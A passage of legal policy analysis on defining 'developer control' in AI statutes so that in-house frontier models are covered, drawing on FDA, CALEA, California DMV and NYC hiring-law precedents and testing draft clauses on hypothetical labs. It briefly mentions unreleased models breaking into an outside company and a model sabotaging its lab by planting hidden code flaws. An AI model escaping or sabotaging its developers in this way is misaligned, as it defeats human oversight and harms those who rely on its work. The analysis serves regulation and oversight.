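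A bill that Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced in Congress in May 2026 would write Jordan's distinction into law but still regulate the service. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), a test would count as in-house if the laboratory that developed it also performed it, or if another laboratory under common ownership in the same corporate organisation did. A protocol that a company sold to unaffiliated laboratories would fall outside that category and might be a device.

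Under an ownership clause like this one, Hazel Labs could share its model with its sister company, Hazel Services, and the use would still be in-house. New York's RAISE Act leaves open whether such use counts as in-house.

Dunn's bill would still regulate in-house tests. Laboratories would have to enter each clinical test in a central database and report deaths from inaccurate results within five days. CMS could order a laboratory to stop offering a test that did not meet a standard of validity, but the bill doesn't require approval before use. A similar rule for AI would require Rowan to list its in-house model with an agency that could later stop its use, but Rowan could start using the model without permission.

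CMS can take some action without the bill, because nobody disputes that it regulates laboratories. Its rules have changed little since 1992. In July 2026 it asked for comments on updating them, including standards for in-house tests and the use of AI to interpret results, according to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026).

### A telephone law for the internet

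The FCC did better with a statute whose drafters expected it to become outdated. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to build networks that police can tap when they have legal authority, but it gives police no new authority to wiretap. Like the AI Kill Switch bill, it requires companies to keep a technical capability ready in case the government lawfully calls for its use.

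CALEA's basic definition of a carrier covers ordinary telephone companies. A further clause lets the FCC add a company that provides switching or transmission if it finds that the service replaces "a substantial portion" of what the local telephone exchange does and that covering the company is in the public interest. The act excludes private networks, and it excludes companies "insofar as" they provide information services, which include storing and retrieving information.

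In 2004 the Justice Department and two of its agencies asked the FCC to cover broadband internet access and calls made over the internet, and the commission agreed the next year. Internet calling clearly replaces telephone calls. Broadband was a harder case because many customers kept their telephones, but it had replaced the earlier use of telephone lines to dial in to the internet.

To make this fit, the FCC (2005) read "a substantial portion" to mean any part of what an individual subscriber used to get from an ordinary telephone line. That reading is generous, because in ordinary English, replacing one minor use of a telephone is not replacing a substantial portion of local telephone service.

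The FCC also had to address the exclusion for information services, because it had already classified broadband as an information service under a different law. It treated broadband as a hybrid, so a company that sold an internet connection with an email account would have to make the connection ready for wiretaps, but not the stored email.

Universities and other groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit and lost by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The majority emphasised that Congress had expressly authorised the FCC to extend the definition. It also found that the two laws had different purposes and wording, and that the words "insofar as" in CALEA suggested one company could be a carrier for part of its business and an information service for the rest.

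Edwards dissented in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, arguing that an agency can't depart from the scheme Congress enacted, however serious the problem. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, criticised the court in CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* for stretching a law written for the telephone system of 1994 to cover the internet of 2006.

The FCC would have a harder case now. The clause on replacement services would still give it discretion, because Congress plainly delegated that decision. But the court accepted the hybrid theory under *Chevron* deference, which courts no longer apply, so Edwards's objection would carry more weight.

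### Where a private network meets a public one

CALEA's exemption for private networks is its closest provision to a carve-out for internal use. The FCC accepted that a university network closed to the general public, on which members exchange messages or search a shared library, appeared to be private. But the commission said that if such a network connects to the internet, whoever provides the facilities supporting that connection is subject to the act.

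The challengers feared that universities would have to rebuild their networks at great expense. They lost, but the American Council on Education told CBS News that it was encouraged by the part of the ruling confirming that the law does not apply to private networks, which many research institutions and companies run.

This test would suit AI better than one based on customers. If Rowan ran its model on an isolated network, a law modelled on CALEA could exempt that system. If Rowan then connected the model to the internet to let it download software or search for papers, the law would cover the connection, even though Rowan still had no outside users. The unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no customers either, but their actions affected a company outside the lab.

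The analogy is imperfect. A wiretap duty concerns messages passing through a connection, so covering the connection achieves most of the duty's purpose. But a dangerous model can do harm without a connection, for instance by inserting a hidden flaw into code that staff later ship in a product. A connection test would therefore miss a model that sabotages its own lab's work, though it would cover one that breaks out.

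The FCC gave companies 18 months to comply. K&L Gates put the deadline at 14 May 2007, about three years after the Justice Department's request. The Kill Switch bill's 90-day deadline for rules looks short by comparison.

### Self-driving cars with someone watching

California's self-driving law applies to technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Companies need a DMV permit to test such cars. On 14 December 2016, without having applied for a permit, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in cars that steered and braked themselves while an employee watched from the driver's seat.

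Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, quoted the definition in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* and said that the company's cars did not meet it because they could not yet drive without someone monitoring them. He also compared them to ordinary cars with advanced driver assistance. Blum (2016), in *Uber's DMV showdown is a make or break for self-driving cars*, quotes him naming Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of people in the area were already using without a permit.

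Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016) called this reading "textually plausible but contextually untenable". California's law required a person in the driver's seat during tests, watching the car and ready to take over. If that person's presence excluded a car from the definition, the testing rules would have applied to almost none of the cars they were written for.

On the day of the launch, the DMV's chief counsel wrote to Uber that the service was illegal without a permit and had to stop, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Two days later Uber refused on a call with reporters, according to Fortune (2016). The same day, the California Attorney General sent Uber a letter noting that 20 other companies had obtained permits and demanding that it remove its cars (*'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to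 Uber*, 2016). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars without waiting for a court to decide.

Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit, and returned to California with a permit in March 2017. A year later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to monitor it was looking at a phone.

The DMV also repaired its definition. A draft in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), published less than three months before Uber's launch, already covered suitable technology "whether or not the technology is engaged". The draft tied the definition to Levels 3 to 5 of an industry scale. At Level 2 a human must supervise constantly, while from Level 3 up the system does the driving, at least in some conditions. Uber could have claimed that its cars were at Level 2.

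The California DMV (2018) addressed that claim in the version of the rules it explained in its statement of reasons. An autonomous test vehicle would include one that performs the driving but needs a test driver or remote operator to "continuously supervise" it. The rules now explicitly covered vehicles that needed monitoring, which Uber had treated as outside them.

Tesla nevertheless had some success with a similar argument. In late 2020 its lawyers told the DMV that the city-driving feature in its "Full Self-Driving" package was only driver assistance, because the owner had to supervise it at all times. The department at first accepted this, but in January 2022 it told a state senator that it was reconsidering, citing federal investigations and videos of dangerous use.

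Tesla was in a better position than Uber because the people supervising its cars were customers who had bought a finished feature and did not look much like test drivers. The levels also depend on what a system's maker designed it to do, which gave Tesla some influence over its own classification. The DMV instead pursued Tesla over its advertising, a case it could win without deciding whether the cars were autonomous. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers.

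Labs could make the same argument about an AI law that covered only models that act "without human supervision". Juniper could assign an engineer to watch its in-house model's activity log and say that the model was supervised, even if the engineer was watching a hundred agents at once. A law could copy California's fix by covering a model that carries out the work itself, even if a person continuously supervises it.

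### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a rule can narrow a law's reach. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among candidates. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates that they use the tool.

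The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to say what "substantially assist" meant. Its 2023 rule limits the phrase to cases in which an employer does one of these things:

- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor;
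- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of a candidate's score on software, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test. The rule covers the software because it has more weight than any other factor. The employer can avoid the audit requirement by weighting all three equally, unless it uses the software's output to overrule other conclusions. In ordinary English, a score that supplies a third of a hiring decision substantially assists it, so the rule seems narrower than the statute's words.

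Outsiders can't see those weights. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers and recorded whether each had posted an audit and a notice for candidates. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had a published audit that an applicant could find.

That figure does not show that 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be ignoring the law, but it might also not use such software, give it too little weight for the rule to apply, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, a missing audit is not evidence of either compliance or violation, a problem the researchers called "null compliance."

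The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool picks 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with poor results could have decided that their tools were out of scope and published nothing. The study could not establish which explanation was right.

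The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had better access. His office audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors did not prove 17 violations, but so large a gap suggests that the city missed much that it could have found.

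The comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Enforcement matters most in these cases, because the city was relying on employers to reveal the facts that would bring them under the law, and applicants could hardly complain about software they didn't know about.

Internal-only models would make this worse. A job applicant deals with the employer and may suspect that software rejected the application, but nobody outside Rowan interacts with its model. The state AI laws also leave part of the decision to labs, because each developer judges whether it uses a model "extensively". One remedy is to make companies report negative answers too. If every large employer that used no covered tool had to file a signed statement saying so, with its reasons, then filing nothing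 would be a violation and a false statement would leave evidence.

### Why some rules held

The rules had different legal foundations and different opponents:

| Rule | What the agency could rely on | Who had reason to resist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, in-house tests | General power to make rules about devices | Laboratories | A court set it aside, and the FDA did not appeal |
| FCC, broadband and internet calls | Express power to add services that replace the telephone | Universities and internet companies | A divided court upheld it |
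| California DMV, supervised test cars | Power over testing permits and vehicle registrations | Uber, later Tesla | Uber gave in without a ruling; Tesla kept selling its feature |
| New York City, hiring tools | Power to implement the law | Job applicants | It stands, with few visible audits |

The FCC stretched its statute almost as far as the FDA did, but the FCC's statute had a clause that anticipated new technology and listed the findings the agency must make before extending the law. The Kill Switch bill also lets an agency revise who is covered, but it only lists factors to consider. If the bill required a finding, for example that a company's internal use poses risks comparable to those of a model on sale, a court would have something definite to review and less reason to suspect that the agency had made up the policy.

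Companies usually go to court over a rule that extends a law to them, because they have money and lawyers, but a rule that narrows a law may never be challenged. No employer had a reason to challenge New York City's definition, and an applicant would first have had to learn that a company used the software. Similarly, no lab would sue if DIGIT, New York's new AI office, announced that a lab uses a model "extensively" only when most of its staff rely on it every day. A legislature that cares about internal use therefore has to guard against an agency reading the law too narrowly as well as too broadly, and the obvious way to prevent a narrow reading is to write a minimum scope into the statute.

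The DMV also had more practical leverage than New York City's consumer department. It ended its dispute with Uber in a week because a car can't lawfully use the road without registration, and because anyone in San Francisco could see the cars. The consumer department had neither advantage with hiring software. A model running on a lab's own servers has no registration like a car's. New York's closest equivalent is its disclosure statement, which Rowan doesn't have to file.

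## Candidate definitions of developer control, tested on cases

A legislature that wanted an AI law to depend on developer control would have to choose a wording before any agency could interpret it. Five candidate clauses follow. The first four depend on a company's rights, abilities or decisions, while the fifth has no control test and depends only on how much a company spends.

- Rights clause: "A company owes these duties for each copy of a frontier model whose use it may lawfully restrict."
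- Off-switch clause: "A company owes these duties for a frontier model if it has the technical ability to stop every running copy."
- Possession clause: "A company owes these duties for a frontier model if it possesses the model's weights."
- Decision clause: "A company owes these duties for each copy of a frontier model if it decides, alone or with others, what to use that copy for and how."
- Spending clause: "A company owes these duties if it and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the preceding calendar year."

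"These duties" are the usual ones, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. "Use" includes use by a company's own staff.

Four of the test cases use labs from earlier examples. Birch sells access to a hosted model, and Alder publishes its model's weights. Juniper earns $4 billion a year from one model and keeps a stronger one for its engineers. Rowan has raised $3 billion, sells nothing and uses its only model in-house.

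In another case, Birch moves all copies of its model to a cloud company's data centre, and the cloud company runs the model and sells access under a contract. In the next, a foreign company steals Juniper's in-house model and runs it. In the last, a bank fine-tunes Birch's hosted model through an online tool, and the new weights stay on Birch's servers. In every case, each lab spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and the other companies don't.

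The table shows who would owe the duties in each case:

| Case | Rights | Off switch | Possession | Decision | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's hosted model | Birch | Birch | Birch | Birch and its customers | Birch |
| Juniper's in-house model | Juniper | Juniper | Juniper | Juniper | Juniper |
| Rowan's in-house model | Rowan | Rowan | Rowan | Rowan | Rowan |
| Alder's published model | Alder, depending on its licence | Nobody | Every company with a copy | Each company, for the copies it runs | Alder |
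| Birch's model at the cloud company | Birch, perhaps the cloud company | Cloud company, and Birch if it has remote access | Cloud company, perhaps Birch | Birch, its customers, perhaps the cloud company | Birch |
| Juniper's model after the theft | Juniper, even for the stolen copy | Nobody | Juniper and the thief | Each, for the copies it runs | Juniper |
| The bank's fine-tuned version | Birch, probably the bank | Birch | Birch | The bank and Birch | Birch |

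### In-house models meet every test

Juniper and Rowan owe duties under all five clauses. A lab that keeps a model to itself may restrict who uses it, can switch it off, has the weights and decides what to do with them. Existing laws that miss an in-house model do so because they require something besides control, usually that outsiders can use the model or that the company has enough revenue. A legislature could adopt almost any of these control tests and still cover closed labs, as long as it left those conditions out.

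Small changes in wording could undo this. If the rights clause applied when a company may restrict *others'* use of a model, Rowan could answer that nobody else uses its model.

Rowan could most easily escape the spending clause. If it spread its $3 billion evenly over four years, it would spend $750 million a year and never reach the threshold. Adding up three years of spending, as the FRONTIER Act does, would solve this, because Rowan would pass $1 billion during its second year.

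### Copies outside the lab

The clauses lead to different results for Alder because most copies of its model are on other people's machines. Under the rights clause, the result depends on Alder's licence. A permissive licence leaves Alder with almost no right to restrict anyone, and as Slater explains, a developer generally can't withdraw that permission from people who have already downloaded the software. A licence that forbids weapons research would keep Alder within the clause, at least formally. Alder could then escape its duties by deleting that ban, which no legislature would want to encourage.

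The possession clause covers Alder but also every hospital and two-person start-up that has downloaded the model. Limiting it to unpublished weights would exempt them, but it would also exempt Alder. The decision clause is more sensible because each company answers for the copies it runs, but nobody answers for a flaw that Alder trained into all of them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) points out that users generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training.

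Once the thief starts running the stolen copy, Juniper can no longer stop every running copy, so under the off-switch clause it would lose its duties even for the copies on its own servers. A lab with poor security could end up with fewer duties than a careful one. Changing the clause to cover "each copy that the company can stop" would fix this.

Under the rights clause, by contrast, Juniper would still owe risk assessments for a copy it can't find, because the thief acquires no rights. The possession and decision clauses cover the thief, who is unlikely to file anything. A regulator mainly needs Juniper to report the theft, and that duty should begin when Juniper discovers the theft, regardless of how much control it still has.

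How the possession clause applies to the cloud company could depend on encryption. Suppose the cloud company stores an encrypted file and only Birch has the key. The cloud company can't read the file, and Birch could say that it no longer possesses the weights. A better clause would cover anyone who holds a usable copy or can demand one. The off-switch clause has a different problem, because the cloud company can cut the power but may know too little about the model to assess its risks.

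The bank shares responsibility under the decision clause, though it may have trained its version on only a few thousand loan letters. It would not be a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, however powerful the original model was. The act's current text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. By contrast, Colorado's AI law treats anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

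There is no agreed point at which a modification becomes substantial. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the European Commission's rule of thumb would make the modifier responsible once further training used about a third of the original computing. SB 1047 would have set the line at 3 × 10^25 operations, or 3% of the original computing, if the work also cost more than $10 million. On the related question of when fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend 15% in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They found a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original computing. None of these figures measures danger directly, since a short training run can remove a model's refusals without making it more capable.

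### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these puzzles by basing coverage on the company. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI labs to banks, which US law often regulates at the company level because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, usually don't become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

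They argue in part that model thresholds are poor proxies for danger. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Both models also did better when given more time to work on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute used to answer.

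The computing used in training is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a lab that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with too little computing to reach the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether the new model counts as covered because the first one was. State legislatures have since settled the easier question of whether to count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Their laws count both but still leave out the computing used to run a model.

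Some risks also don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the lab's safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together, for example if one is a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has that knowledge.

For closed labs, the best argument for the company-based approach is that regulators wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model. Labs can change in-house models every day, and Kwon and Casper warn that a lab could call each small change immaterial even if the changes together made the model much more capable. That claim would matter less if a covered company had to report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or using.

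However, a company-based test doesn't necessarily cover closed labs. Ball's separate draft also regulates companies by size, but its threshold of 25 million monthly users would leave out Rowan. Whether a test counts users or spending matters more here than whether it applies to companies or models.

Spending also has weaknesses. Rowan might rent its computing while Juniper buys chips and spreads the cost over several years. An investor might pay Rowan in cloud credits, so little cash changes hands. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, advises against using training compute alone. But it says training compute may still be the most attractive measure of cost, because other options are hard to calibrate across developers. The sample clause is also vague about which research counts. One element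 is an aim to build models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could argue about that for as long as they could about training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that compute thresholds eventually cover too many companies is also weaker when the duties are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registration, where covering a harmless model has little downside.

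The hardest objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models that cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, but argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight. That seems right, but it leaves cheaper models to some other law. The spending clause also can't assign duties for particular copies of a model. It identifies Birch as a company to watch but doesn't determine whether Birch or the cloud company must be able to stop the model.

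### Two ways to shed a duty

If control triggers duties, a developer can escape them by publishing the model's weights. This is clearest under the off-switch clause, because Alder can't stop copies on other people's machines. Juniper would be foolish to publish the weights of a product that earns $4 billion just to avoid paperwork. Publishing would be more tempting if the model earned nothing, for example if it were an old one that a struggling lab could no longer afford to secure. Even a few such cases could matter, because nobody can recall published weights.

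If making a model available triggers the duties, a developer can avoid them by keeping the model in-house. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, for example, would require developers of very large models to hand over code and weights on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper observe that a company could run a powerful in-house model for years without officials finding out, even though doing so would violate the duty to cooperate.

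Staying in-house is usually the cheaper of the two, because the lab loses sales but can still use the model. No lab would give up billions in revenue to avoid New York's short transparency report. But a lab could use a model internally for an extra six months before releasing it, and heavier duties at release would make that delay more attractive. Labs also have competitive reasons to use their best models for their own research first, so the law would add to an existing incentive.

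### Matching each duty to a trigger

Both incentives weaken if each duty has its own trigger, based on what a company needs to be able to do to perform it:

- A company that trains a frontier model must test it, document it and report serious incidents that it learns about.
- A company that holds a usable copy of unpublished weights must secure them and report any theft.
- A company that runs the model, for customers or for its own staff, must monitor it and be able to stop the copies it runs.
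- A company that makes the model available to others must publish its capabilities and limits.
- A company above the spending threshold must have a safety framework and report regularly on all its models.

Juniper would then owe every duty for its in-house model except the one to inform the public. If Juniper published the weights, it would have to inform the public and would no longer have to secure the weights, but it would still have to test and document the model. The cloud company would have to secure Birch's weights and keep a working off switch, but it would not have to assess the risks of a model it didn't build. The bank would owe nothing, because Birch trained the original model and runs the modified one.

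The duty to keep an off switch must not depend on already having one, because a lab could then escape the duty by never building the switch. The Kill Switch bill avoids this problem by basing coverage on other facts, such as revenue.

One drawback of separate triggers is that companies may each leave a task to the other. If Birch keeps remote access to its model at the cloud company, Birch and the cloud company might each assume the other is reading the activity logs. The law could make the developer responsible unless a written contract gives the task to someone else.

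The duties for running a model also require the law to distinguish testing it from using it. Kwon and Casper suggest basing this on what the system does, such as whether the organisation relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That fits the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the lab's own account of what the system does. Their alternative is a limit on the total computing used to run the model, which is easier to check.

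Suppose the limit is 10^23 operations. A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) needs roughly 10^12 operations per token, so the limit allows about 100 billion tokens. If 500 engineers have agents that each process 20 million tokens a day, the lab will reach the limit in ten days. But safety tests and reinforcement learning also involve running the model, so a lab that tested carefully might reach the limit before anyone had used the model for work. A regulator could exempt logged tests, but it would then have to check the logs.

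### Duties that outlast release, theft and sale

The state laws already start from the fact that a company trained a model, which is true whether the company publishes the model or keeps it secret. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* says that a company that qualifies as a frontier developer for a model remains subject to the act for that model. Similarly, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce, and the words "or used" make it harder for a developer to escape the act by keeping a model in-house.

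Duties that continue after release must be ones the developer can still perform, such as warning users about flaws. Alder can't report how strangers use their copies, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that developers of open models in particular may lack information about a model's later effects. So Alder's duties after release should depend on what it learns. The heavier duties should come before publication, while Alder can still decide not to publish. Its tests should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

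Selling a model could also end duties that ought to continue. Suppose Rowan sells its only copy, with all its rights, to a trading firm that has never trained a frontier model. Rowan no longer has a model to monitor, and the trading firm isn't a frontier developer under New York's definition. The state requires only large frontier developers to file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. A successor clause could close this gap by passing the developer's duties to whoever acquires the weights before publication.

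Splitting up a company is the more familiar way to avoid a threshold. The spending clause prevents this by counting affiliates together, as the state laws do for revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause doesn't mention affiliates, but they point to existing remedies, such as the common-control tests in banking law and courts' power to disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners abuse it. They also argue that so few companies work at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious.

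That is convincing for a corporate group, but less so for independent companies. Three labs with no common owner could each pay $400 million towards one model. New York's act might cover them, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A spending clause should use similar words and state that the partners' spending on a joint project is added together.

A law could also enforce a lab's in-house duties by restricting its external releases until it shows that it is complying, an option Kwon and Casper mention. Juniper would take that threat seriously because it needs to sell its next model. Rowan has nothing to release, so regulators would need penalties that don't depend on sales.

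### What belongs in the statute

The statute should settle who is covered and why, and the agency should settle measurements and procedures that are likely to change.

| Part of the law | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law covers in-house use and labs without revenue | Statute | This is a policy choice that a court might not let an agency make, and a later agency could reverse it |
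| Which trigger goes with which duty | Statute | Changing a trigger changes who owes the duty |
| Whether duties survive release or sale | Statute | A lab needs to know before it does something irreversible |
| When one company controls another | Statute, by reference to the SEC's Rule 405 | Lawyers and courts already know the test |
| First thresholds for computing and spending | Statute | The law can start working before the agency writes any rules |
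| Later thresholds and what they measure | Regulation | Training methods and costs change |
| When testing becomes use | Regulation, with a minimum in the statute | The line depends on how labs work |
| How much modification shifts responsibility | Regulation | The evidence is thin and existing figures differ widely |
| How a lab and a cloud company divide tasks | Regulation | Technical arrangements vary |

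Legislators may refuse to let an agency decide which developers a law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Under the final act, a state department can only recommend changes to which developers are covered.

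The agency needs more freedom to change technical measures, and even to replace them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing to run a model can cut the computing needed to train it by a factor of about 100. A lab might therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations by training one with 10^24, well below both the state and EU thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would also cover many weaker models, so the agency might do better to add a separate test for the computing used to run a model.

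A spending threshold can stay in the statute longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier and their budgets to change more slowly than the models. That is plausible for now, but if AI systems take over much of the research, a small company might do for $100 million what once cost $1 billion. The agency should therefore be able to lower the threshold after publishing its evidence and taking comments.

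If a statute sets starting thresholds, it can still be applied when the agency is late in setting its own. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, President Biden's 2023 order on AI used this approach, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

The statute could stop an agency from defining in-house use too narrowly by providing that such use begins no later than when a company puts a model's work into a product or uses the model to train another one. The agency could still set an earlier starting point.
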